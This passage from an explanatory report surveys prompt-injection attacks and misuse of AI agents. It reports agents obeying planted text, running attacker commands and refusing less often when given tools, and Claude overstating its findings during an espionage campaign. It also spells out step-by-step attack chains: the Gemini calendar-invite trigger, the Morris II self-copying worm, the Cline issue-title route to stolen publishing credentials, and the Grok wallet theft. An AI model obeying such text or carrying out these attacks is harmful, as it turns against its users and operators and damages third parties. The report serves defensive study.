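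Google had designed the system to prevent one compromised part from controlling another. A main model, the orchestrator, plans the work and starts specialised agents for the calendar, email or home appliances. The calendar agent can't start the home agent, and its working context stays private. But the orchestrator receives the calendar agent's output, which in this case included the invitation's title. The title contained an instruction for Gemini to wait for a common reply, such as "thanks" or "great", before using the home agent.

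Brodt and colleagues explain that this delay gets around a defence in which the system settles its plan before it reads outside content. During the first request, the plan was only to read the calendar. The user's thanks started a new turn and let the model choose actions again, with the planted title already in its context. Checking whether the user had just spoken would not have stopped the attack, because the user had sent a message, even though it didn't authorise opening a window.

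Using the same approach, the researchers deleted calendar events, turned on a boiler and got an Android phone to join a Zoom call and stream video. They demonstrated 14 scenarios, all on their own Gemini accounts and in their own surroundings. The attacker needs the victim's email address and a calendar that accepts the invitation. Some users restrict invitations from unknown senders, but the researchers expect most to keep the default setting. A colleague or former partner might still get past the restriction.

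Nassi and colleagues rate 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk, based on their own ratings of the possible damage and of factors such as the equipment and expertise an attacker would need. The 73% is not an attack success rate. They reported the flaws to Google in February 2025, and Google responded with more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect planted instructions. Google described the techniques as "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

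### Copying the text to other assistants

A further possibility is that planted text makes an assistant pass it on. The Morris II study demonstrated this with email assistants in March 2024. Its text had two parts, one asking for a harmful action and the other asking the assistant to reproduce the whole message in its output. As Brodt and colleagues summarise it, the attack worked roughly like this:

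1. The attacker emails the text to someone whose assistant searches old messages when it drafts replies.
2. The email stays in the mailbox until the assistant retrieves it for a later reply.
3. The model follows the text. It may leak information or produce spam, and it includes a copy of the text in the outgoing email.
4. The recipient's assistant stores that email, and the process can begin again.

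The same text planted on a popular web page can also reach many agents, but here each victim's assistant helps spread it, and the messages come from people the next victims know.

Whether such a worm spreads depends on how many assistants each infected one sends the text to (*n*) and what share of them copy it (*p*). On average, each infection causes *n* × *p* new ones. If an assistant reaches 20 others and 2% of them copy the text, each infection causes 0.4 new ones and the worm soon dies out. If 10% copy it, each infection causes two, and the tenth round alone produces about 1,000 infections.

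A moderate improvement in resistance could therefore stop an outbreak, even though it would only reduce the number of ordinary thefts. But the calculation doesn't account for the clustering that is likely when many assistants use the same model.

Later demonstrations used other channels. Prompt Infection, from October 2024, passed instructions between agents in the same system. AgentHopper, from December 2025, spread between AI coding assistants through code repositories. ZombieAgent, from January 2026, had ChatGPT replicate the attacker's text. Like Morris II, these were researchers' tests, not public outbreaks.

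### The Cline case

The attack on Cline in February 2026 reached the public. Cline is an open-source AI coding tool whose makers claimed 5 million installations. In December 2025, they set up an agent to sort bug reports, called issues, on GitHub. The agent could run shell commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw. His account, published as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how an attacker could get from an issue to Cline's published software:

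1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a helper package before continuing.
2. The agent installs it. The package includes a script that runs automatically, so the attacker's code starts without the model ever seeing it.
3. The code fills the project's build cache, where GitHub keeps files to speed up later jobs, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub deletes older entries to make room, and the code replaces them with altered files.
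4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the job that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads those files, and the attacker's code steals the publishing credentials.

The credentials for the nightly version could also publish the main one.

Khan tested the first two steps on a copy of the project, using his own Anthropic account. The agent ran his command in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. It used Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The attack may have worked partly because Cline's software pasted the issue title straight into the agent's instructions. Training a model to distrust tool results helps little when the attacker's text arrives some other way. The command may also have seemed routine, because installing a missing tool is a normal step before starting work.

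Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and wrote again three times, but got no useful answer. His copy of the project was public, and someone else seems to have found it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) uses public archives to reconstruct what happened next. On 28 January, 12 days before Khan published anything about the flaw, an unknown account opened an issue on the real Cline project with a title closely resembling Khan's test. Over the following week, Khan saw Cline's nightly jobs fail in a way that suggested someone had poisoned the cache, possibly with a tool he had released himself.

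Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes. It then replaced its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for the npm package registry and left the exposed one active. The next day Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working credentials. He told Cline, which assured him it had replaced them all.

On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline's own report, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), describes one change besides the version number, which made installing the package also install OpenClaw. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared. The release stayed available for about eight hours. LWN (2026) reports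 about 4,000 downloads, a figure that *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* credits to StepSecurity. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people affected may have been smaller.

Khan's demonstration and the later attack were separate events that used the same flaw. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan later stressed that he had tested only on his copy, not on Cline's own project. Bargury is confident that the attacker got in through the January issue. Khan calls it the most obvious path but doesn't treat it as certain, and according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen. Bargury infers that the attacker was probably a bug hunter proving a point, since the added package was legitimate software.

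Cline found no evidence that anyone had taken user data, and Rizwan describes OpenClaw as posing no security risk. That description understates the risk, because HiddenLayer had shown two weeks earlier that OpenClaw runs commands without asking. Installing OpenClaw is less serious than connecting it to a mailbox and leaving it running, but an attacker could have used the same token to publish malware instead.

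Most of the failures behind the incident were ordinary ones:

| What went wrong | Type of failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeyed an instruction in an issue title | AI failure | Outside code could run |
| Strangers could start an agent with shell access | Excessive permissions for an AI agent | An attacker needed only a GitHub account |
| The sorting and publishing jobs shared a cache | Ordinary security failure | Code from one job could reach the other |
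| Nightly credentials could publish main releases | Ordinary security failure | A theft from the test version endangered everyone |
| Cline didn't act on Khan's report for 39 days | Ordinary security failure | Someone else had time to use the flaw |
| Cline deleted the wrong token | Ordinary security failure | The exposed token still worked eight days later |

The same unknown account had tried a similar attack on a New Relic test project the day before it targeted Cline, according to Bargury. That project had no AI agent. The attacker put shell commands into the name of a code branch, hoping an automated script would run them. A carelessly written script can therefore be exploited in the same way as a language model, though programmers can fix this flaw in a script much as they prevent SQL injection.

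### Does the comparison with malware help?

Brodt and colleagues argue that the comparison shifts attention from the first instruction to everything that follows it. Two assistants may be equally easy to fool, but an attacker can do much less with one that has no memory and can't send messages. Someone assessing an agent can go through the stages and check whether it can save text, fetch new instructions or reach other systems. A test that only measures how often a model obeys planted text would miss these capabilities.

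The comparison with malware is less useful for predicting how an attack will behave. Ordinary malware does much the same thing each time it runs on a suitable machine, but planted text has no effect until a model acts on it, and the result can change with the wording, the model or chance. A model update may disable an attack even if nobody has found the planted text.

The number of stages is also a poor guide to the harm. Morris II went through five stages in a demonstration, while a planted instruction that makes an agent transfer money could do serious damage in only two, initial access and the transfer itself.

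In the Cline case, the text mattered only until the agent installed the package. Conventional code then poisoned the cache and stole the credentials without further use of a model. Brodt and colleagues note that running outside code can begin a separate, ordinary kill chain. Most of the Cline attack belongs to that second chain, and an agent that could read issues but not run commands would not have started it.

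## What changes when the attacker is the system's own user?

An outside attacker plants text in an email or a bug report because they have no other way to give the agent instructions. The agent's user can type instructions directly. When that user is the attacker, the attack goes against the wishes of the operator who deployed the agent, the developer who trained its model, and anyone the agent's actions harm.

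A system's own user can be the attacker in two different ways. A customer can misuse an agent that a company offers to the public, for example to get a refund the company doesn't owe. Or a criminal can pay for a general-purpose agent, such as a coding assistant, and use it to break into someone else's network.

Hardy's confused deputy describes the customer well, since the person who overwrote Tymshare's billing file was also the compiler's user. It describes the criminal badly, because a coding agent that attacks a network on its user's orders is obeying the person it was built to serve. The agent may run on the criminal's own machine and use passwords stolen from the victim. Limiting the agent to its user's own files and accounts would achieve little, because the criminal mainly gains its skill and labour.

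The formal account of violations fits a criminal user no better, because it assumes the user is trustworthy. The criminal lacks permission from the network's owner, who isn't part of the conversation.

### A customer and a shop's agent

Suppose a shop's support agent can look up orders and issue refunds. A dishonest customer might tell it to ignore the refund limit, ask for another customer's address, or falsely claim that a parcel never arrived. In the first two cases, the customer is trying to make the agent do something the shop doesn't allow. The false claim is ordinary fraud, which also works on human staff. It needs no prompt injection, since the agent may apply the shop's rules correctly to a false statement.

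Many defences against planted text don't help here because they judge the agent's actions by the user's request. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate model that reviews every tool call. It checks whether the tool suits the role the operator gave the agent, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. A fraudulent refund passes the last two checks because the user asked for it. Only the first check reflects the shop's interests, and it covers which tool the agent calls, not how much money it sends.

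In the AgentVisor tests of direct injection, attacks succeeded 83% to 97% of the time without a defence and never with AgentVisor. But the 4,900 attacks tried to replace one language task with another, drawn from a set of seven, which is probably easier to notice than a refund slightly above the limit. A shop can protect customer records without relying on the model's judgement by giving the agent access only to the logged-in customer's account.

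Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a real attack of roughly this kind. A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 injected instructions into the automated system that an AI vendor used for evaluations. The system disclosed the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The group used those keys to continue attacking the vendor and other targets. It later attacked about 30 AI companies in four days with similar techniques.

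### Do refusals carry over to tool use?

A shop can restrict its agent to a few tools, but a general agent with so few would be much less useful, so its developer depends more on the model refusing harmful requests. The comparisons described earlier found that a model can refuse in text and still make an unsafe tool call. A related question is whether a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation also refuses a harmful job that takes several steps.

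*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of whether agents carry out harmful requests from their own users. It starts with 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and expands them to 440 by removing details or adding a hint about which tool to use first. The tools are simulated and have no outside effects. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. A program checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and emailed the right address, and a second model judges only whether the email asks for a passport.

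An agent can earn partial credit on each task, and its harm score is the average across tasks. The score depends on how much of the task the agent completes, because an agent that agrees to help but does the work badly causes less damage. Each task also has a harmless counterpart, which is used to measure how well the agent performs when it has no reason to refuse.

Some models rarely refused. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the tasks and had a harm score of 82.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. A simple jailbreak written for chatbots and slightly adapted for agents raised Claude's score to 68.7%. On the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, the jailbroken Claude did about as well as on the harmless versions, so the jailbreak hadn't made it less competent. The same jailbreak left the harm score of Llama 3.1 405B at 4.3%.

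To test whether models refuse as often when acting as agents as they do in chat, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of the agent tasks as questions that a chatbot could answer without tools. GPT-4o and three Claude models all refused more often in chat, by 22.7 percentage points for GPT-4o but only about 7 for each Claude model. The published percentages all fit a sample of 44 tasks, although the paper mentions 76. If the sample was 44, each Claude model's gap is a difference of three tasks.

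These models are now old. In September 2026, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues used AgentHarm's tasks to test eight open-weight models (*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*). They kept the harmful request the same and changed only the instructions and tools around it. When the models had tools and an instruction to act, all eight refused less often, and their refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points.

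| Model | Source | Refused in conversation | Refused with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 72.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 95.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rodríguez and colleagues | 94.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | Rodríguez and colleagues | 96.8% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Rodríguez and colleagues | 93.5% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Rodríguez and colleagues | 99.8% | 79.4% |

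Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference by itself. Refusals fell by 8.5 to 54.5 points once the input contained the tool descriptions, even with instructions to answer in words. The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain because Rodríguez and colleagues scored conversations with a judge model but scored the other conditions by checking for particular tool calls. They also turned off the models' reasoning where they could.

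Models with tools still seem to retain the information that a request is harmful, because the researchers could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones by examining the models' internal activity. But at the same measured level of harmfulness, a model was less likely to refuse when it had tools.

Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal linked to refusal was weaker when the models had tools in four of the five they tested. Restoring the signal prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model stopped calling tools altogether. Explicit safety instructions also helped some models more than others. The share of requests that Gemma 3 27B refused in chat but then acted on unsafely fell from 25% to 3% with these instructions, while for Qwen3-14B it fell only from 63% to 39%. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026)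 extends the comparison to models that handle images as well as text.

The 2026 studies by Gupta and Rodríguez and their colleagues tested only open-weight models, so their figures can't be applied to Claude, which the criminals in the cases below used. AgentHarm's tasks also make their harmful purpose explicit in a single message, so a model could refuse every task and still help someone who never reveals a harmful purpose.

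### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

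The group connected Claude to standard security-testing tools, mostly open source, through the Model Context Protocol. The group's software divided each operation into tasks, gave them to several Claude agents and tracked the results. The agents mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

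People still made the main decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

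Security researchers outside Anthropic criticised the report when it appeared. It names no victims and contains no server addresses, malware samples or other technical traces that would let anyone check its account. Some critics also doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed.

The 80% to 90% figure deserves particular caution because Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and could see only what happened on Claude. It would have largely missed the time people spent building the software or checking a password elsewhere. The figure is also a poor measure of importance, since choosing a target takes minutes but determines what follows. The evidence that Claude did most of the hands-on work is stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

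### A Russian operation in 2026

The most important similar case in Anthropic's September 2026 report is GTG-20006, an espionage operation against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. The attackers mainly targeted Ukrainian and European governments, diplomats and defence companies, and were particularly interested in military drones. They copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. In a separate intrusion, they took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

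AI agents helped GTG-20006 at every stage, from finding targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Normally, when a security company learns to recognise a piece of malware, the attackers have to spend time rewriting it. GTG-20006's agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, modified it until it went undetected. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, though it claims only that attackers can outpace them "at least in theory".

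A person still made each targeting decision and adjusted the automated workflows. Anthropic gives no percentage for the AI's share of the work this time, but it does provide more details that others can check, including malware names and technical indicators. Microsoft had already described the group's hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July. Its report supports the claim that the attacks happened, but not Anthropic's account of what Claude did in them.

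Other groups in the report gave their agents more freedom. An affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But more autonomy didn't always mean more harm. According to Anthropic, a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

### Why ordinary-looking steps are hard to recognise

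Security staff routinely scan networks, test passwords and examine databases, so a request to do one of these things isn't necessarily part of an attack. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the attackers' software held the overall plan, and each agent received only a technical task that, according to Anthropic, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". A classifier that reads only one such task can't detect the attackers' goal, because the task doesn't reveal it. Chu similarly points out that attacks on agents can cause harm through a combination of actions that are each authorised.

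Putting the tasks back together helps, but it doesn't prove that the user is an attacker. Companies hire testers to attack their networks, and those testers run the same scans and write the same kinds of attack code with the network owner's permission. The model usually has only the user's word that the owner agreed, so a developer who refused all such work would also turn away many of the people who protect networks.

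The number of suspicious techniques an account uses isn't a reliable measure of how dangerous it is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The median account used 16 techniques from MITRE's catalogue. GTG-1002 used 30, about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk, and some low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because its software let Claude carry out a long chain of steps and choose each next step based on the results.

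### What developers do about it

Developers can examine an account's activity over time as well as its individual requests. GTG-1002's continued activity eventually exposed it, and Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims. Guru and colleagues now give accounts a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. They add these factors instead of multiplying them, so an account with working malware but no known victim still gets attention. Anthropic is also developing ways to detect patterns such as long autonomous attacks.

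The share of banned accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Attackers may be getting more from AI, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection could also have contributed to the rise. They selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the figures don't describe all criminal use of Claude.

Account monitoring works less well when an attacker uses someone else's account. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. In both cases, the activity appeared under the key owners' names. Developers also can't monitor how a criminal uses an open-weight model after downloading it.

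Anthropic therefore blocks some requests to its most capable models immediately, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. Its Cyber Verification Program lets approved security practitioners continue work that could serve either attackers or defenders. Verification makes it harder to pose as a professional, but it can't by itself show that the owner of a particular network has agreed to a test.

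Developers can also delay or restrict access to a model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic studies the cyber abilities of its most capable model before making it widely available. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. It credits safeguards that limit their use for harmful cyber tasks, but we would also expect fewer cases if fewer people could use the models. Restricting a model can also lead attackers to seek access to it. GTG-50020, the group that stole keys from the AI vendor, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says they all failed.

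## How much of this has happened outside the laboratory?

The espionage campaigns that Anthropic disclosed had real victims, but the attackers in those cases were giving orders to agents they controlled. Attacks that turn an agent against its own user are much easier to find in research papers than in records of crime. When someone claims that such attacks are happening "in the wild", they may have any of four grades of evidence:

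1. Planted: somebody has put text meant for AI systems on a live website or in another real channel.
2. Read: a log or other record shows that an agent took in the text.
3. Acted on: the agent did something that its user or operator hadn't permitted.
4. Loss: somebody lost money, data or control of an account as a result.

A web page that tells AI agents to send $5,000 is evidence that someone wrote the instruction, but not that any agent has opened the page. The file-wiping instruction in Amazon's Q extension is also graded "planted", because Amazon says it never ran. Researchers' attacks on their own accounts, such as EchoLeak or the Manus email, fall outside the four grades because they only show what an attacker could do.

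### Planted text on the public web

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software first picked out pages with phrases typical of prompt injection, but most of the matches came from articles about prompt injection. Google therefore used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by purpose and check whether it belonged to the page around it, and people reviewed the results.

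Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Others were meant to make assistants recommend a business or to keep AI systems away. One, on a single site, was meant to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several commands to delete files, but most looked like experiments or jokes by individual site owners. It found no significant use of the more advanced techniques researchers published in 2025.

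Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Two snapshots three months apart are also weak evidence of a trend.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing counts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the archive's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. After checking the matches, they counted 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages came from only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). Using two search engines for internet-connected machines, they found more instructions, for a total of 15,387. They sorted these by apparent goal, and some had more than one.

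| Apparent goal | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Extract confidential data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 attempts to extract data targeted only the system's own instructions. Another 157 instructions, counted under disruption, contained destructive commands such as deleting a database.

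The researchers also tested whether models obey this text. They took 100 of the planted instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. For closed commercial models, the figure was 5 of 800. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the researchers supplied the page as plain text, which removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden. In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. None of the models had tools, so the test is weak evidence of what a full agent would do, and some of the low rates came from pages too long for the model to process.

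Both searches have large gaps. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, because it skips pages that require a login or forbid automated copying. A search for known phrases will miss unusual wording. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a malicious site can show planted text only to AI agents and serve an innocent page to everyone else. And a web archive can't contain private emails, calendar invitations or a company's error logs, which carried many of the attacks described earlier. The counts therefore cover the route that is easiest to observe, and attackers may prefer others.

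### What security companies have found

Three security companies published similar findings in 2026. All three sell products that they present as protection against these attacks, so they have a reason to look for planted text but also to make it sound dangerous.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, describes one case at length and 12 more briefly. The main case, also the most clearly criminal, is a page advertising "military glasses" with fake customer comments and 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a real ad checker. It rates severity by what would happen if an agent obeyed, so a hidden comment telling an agent to delete its database is rated critical, however unlikely it is to work. The most common goal in its data, at 28.6%,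 was to make the AI produce irrelevant output.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published in April, describes ten examples found by the security company Forcepoint. One is a complete set of steps for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and another is an instruction for coding agents to delete what appears to be a backup folder. Several don't look like serious attempts at crime. One site owner asks for the word "cows" in summaries of his page, another wants a poem about corn, and a third labels the planted text "AI funnies". An attempt that Sewani classifies as the theft of a secret key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", hackers' term for the hidden answer in a puzzle contest. Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but the evidence is only text on web pages, with no example of an agent that obeyed it.

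Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July, examines two campaigns that look more like organised fraud. The first targets coding agents that search for help with a fake software library. Hidden text tells the agent it can fix an error by buying a $3 licence, by card or by sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a particular wallet. After a cryptocurrency payment, the site displays a fake licence key. The second uses a site that imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tells AI systems to treat the imitation as the official site.

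Zscaler tested the first site on an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit. Four of 26 models paid, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", but the agent was its own and the money wasn't real. The site's wallet had received payments, but these don't show that any agent fell for it, because they were larger than the amounts the site requests and human visitors see the same payment options. The DeBank imitation was less convincing. No model accepted it when the researchers also supplied the real site, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted it in one of the tests without the real site.

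The companies' cases overlap, so adding them up would count some twice. The page requesting $5,000 appears in both Unit 42's list and Sewani's. A site that tries to make agents buy running shoes appears both in Unit 42's list and among the sites that Zscaler links to the fake library.

Other publications have overstated the same findings. After Google's search, AI News (2026) wrote that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents, which Google hadn't reported. On a page promoting its products, Forcepoint calls Sewani's ten examples "working attacks". The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, states in an AI-generated summary that the two campaigns Zscaler described caused financial losses. Zscaler had only found planted text and run a test, so anyone counting incidents from that monitor would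 record a loss that Zscaler hadn't found.

### Do criminals have ready-made tools for this?

Criminals who send phishing emails can buy ready-made kits, and a similar market for planted instructions would let many more people try. These searches found only indirect evidence of such a market. Sewani argues that the same wording on unrelated sites suggests "organized tooling", and Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the instructions.

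But sites can share wording without a criminal toolkit. One template in their data appears on 1,018 hosts, almost always once per host, and tells the AI to repeat a fixed phrase forever, which would gain a criminal nothing. You would expect this pattern if site owners had copied a configuration file or installed the same server software. They could also have copied the instruction from each other as a joke.

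Two other cases show better signs of automation. Google found an elaborate search-ranking instruction that seemed to come from marketing software. Zscaler traced the fake library to a GitHub account with ten projects, each leading to a similar site with a different theme, such as restaurant bookings or visa applications. This suggests one operator has a repeatable way to produce such sites, but not that anyone is selling the method.

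### Agents that read or obeyed the text

*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes an attempt to find out whether AI agents visiting a personal website would obey hidden instructions. For 11 days in April, each page contained one of three instructions in tiny white type, asking any AI agent to request a particular web address and include its own name. The server logged 59 requests, of which 11 were the experimenter's own tests.

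The remaining 48 can't all be counted as hijacked agents, because a simple crawler that collects every address on a page might request this one without using a model. The experiment therefore treated a request as fully confirmed only if it identified the planted instruction and included the agent's name. Such a request would be evidence that an agent had read the text and acted on it, even though the action was harmless.

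Tenet Security says more than 100 agents acted on false error reports written by its researchers. If the count is right, these cases would also count as "acted on". They show that agents in use are vulnerable, but not that criminals have exploited them.

### The theft from Grok's wallet

The best-documented theft by way of a stranger's text took place in May 2026. It involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and Bankrbot, a trading bot that acts on messages posted on the social network X. Bankr, the service behind the bot, had automatically created a cryptocurrency wallet for Grok's account. The published accounts agree on the outline:

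1. The attacker sent Grok's wallet a membership token. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, this expanded what the wallet was allowed to transfer.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it.
3. Grok replied in public with the translation, which was an instruction to transfer tokens. The reply also tagged Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot took the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion tokens of a cryptocurrency called DRB to the attacker's address.

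The recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon afterwards. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts their value at about $150,000, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* puts it at about $200,000. Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said about 80% of the funds had come back and the rest was in dispute. The disputed part is worth about $30,000 at the lower valuation.

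The transfer is the most certain part of this account, because it took place on Base, a public blockchain where anyone can look up transactions. The cause is less certain, because someone deleted the original message before CryptoSlate could examine it, and the attacker may have used other tricks besides the Morse code. The AI Incident Database entry therefore uses "reportedly" for nearly every step.

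Grok only translated a message and posted the result, which it does for anyone who asks. The theft happened because Bankrbot treated a post from Grok's account as an instruction from the wallet's owner. As with EchoLeak, the model produced text and other software acted on it. The founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so no user was watching the valuable tokens in it, and any stranger could influence what happened to them. Because that situation is unusual, the theft is poor evidence of how often ordinary users lose money.

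Two other cases probably count as "loss". In one, GTG-50020 stole keys from an AI vendor's evaluation system, though only Anthropic has reported this and it did not name the vendor. The other is Cline, where the hijacked agent was the most likely way in. The Nx malware also caused losses, but it could have stolen files without the AI assistants.

| Evidence | Highest grade reached | What remains uncertain |
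|---|---|---|
| Google; Khodayari and colleagues; Unit 42; Sewani | Planted | Whether any visiting agent obeyed |
| Zscaler | Planted, with a laboratory test | Whether any agent outside the test paid |
| *Prompt Injection Experiment* | Possibly acted on | How many requests came from agents |
| Tenet Security's false error reports | Acted on, if the count is right | Whether criminals have used the method |
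| Cline | Loss | Whether the hijacked agent was the way in |
| AI vendor attacked by GTG-50020 | Loss | Everything beyond Anthropic's account |
| Bankrbot | Loss | The exact message that caused the transfer |

### Why are there so few confirmed losses?

Researchers regularly hijack agents, but few losses outside the laboratory have been confirmed. One possible explanation is that criminals have easier methods. They already know how to deceive people and steal passwords, while planting instructions requires finding an agent with the right access and wording that works on it. Google gives a version of this explanation, noting that attackers weigh the resources an attack requires against its benefits and have regarded indirect injection as exotic and difficult. The more serious cases fit this explanation because the planted text was added to an ordinary scam. The page with the military glasses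 was meant to take money from human buyers and needed the hidden text only to get past an ad checker. The fake library Zscaler reported would take money from a programmer as readily as from an agent.

Agents have also lacked the access that would make them worth attacking. Google says that hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably. For example, a program that can only summarise a page can't follow an instruction to send $5,000. The confirmed losses are consistent with this, since the systems involved did have valuable access. A post could empty Grok's wallet, the vendor's evaluation system held valuable keys, and Cline's agent could run commands for anyone with a GitHub account.

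Defences do not seem to be the main reason for the lack of losses. Closed models rarely obeyed the planted text that Khodayari and colleagues collected, and they explicitly identified it as an attack in about a quarter of runs, but most of that text was crude. If defences were the main reason, we would expect many skilled attempts to fail, but the searches of the public web found few skilled attempts of any kind. Companies that filter email may see more skilled attempts.

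Skilled researchers still get past defences. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported in August that an attack researchers had demonstrated for stealing users' chats still worked, although they had told xAI about it in June. Gavish (2026), a member of the security team responsible for Google Workspace's defences, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

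Finally, victims may not notice an attack, or may not report it. Copying data leaves the original in place, and in an attack like ShadowLeak the victim's employer may not see the data leave. The Bankrbot theft became known partly because both the conversation and the transfer were public. A similar theft from a private mailbox might never become known. This explanation is weaker for stolen money, which people do notice, but they might blame a stolen card number and never examine what their agent had read.

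The first two explanations have the most evidence, but neither is a reason to expect losses to stay rare. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using agents to cut costs. Undetected data theft is the hardest possibility to rule out from public sources. Companies that run agents can check more easily, because their logs can record the documents an agent read and the calls it made afterwards. They could search old runs for planted text followed by an action the user never requested.

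## Can the surrounding software stop the action?

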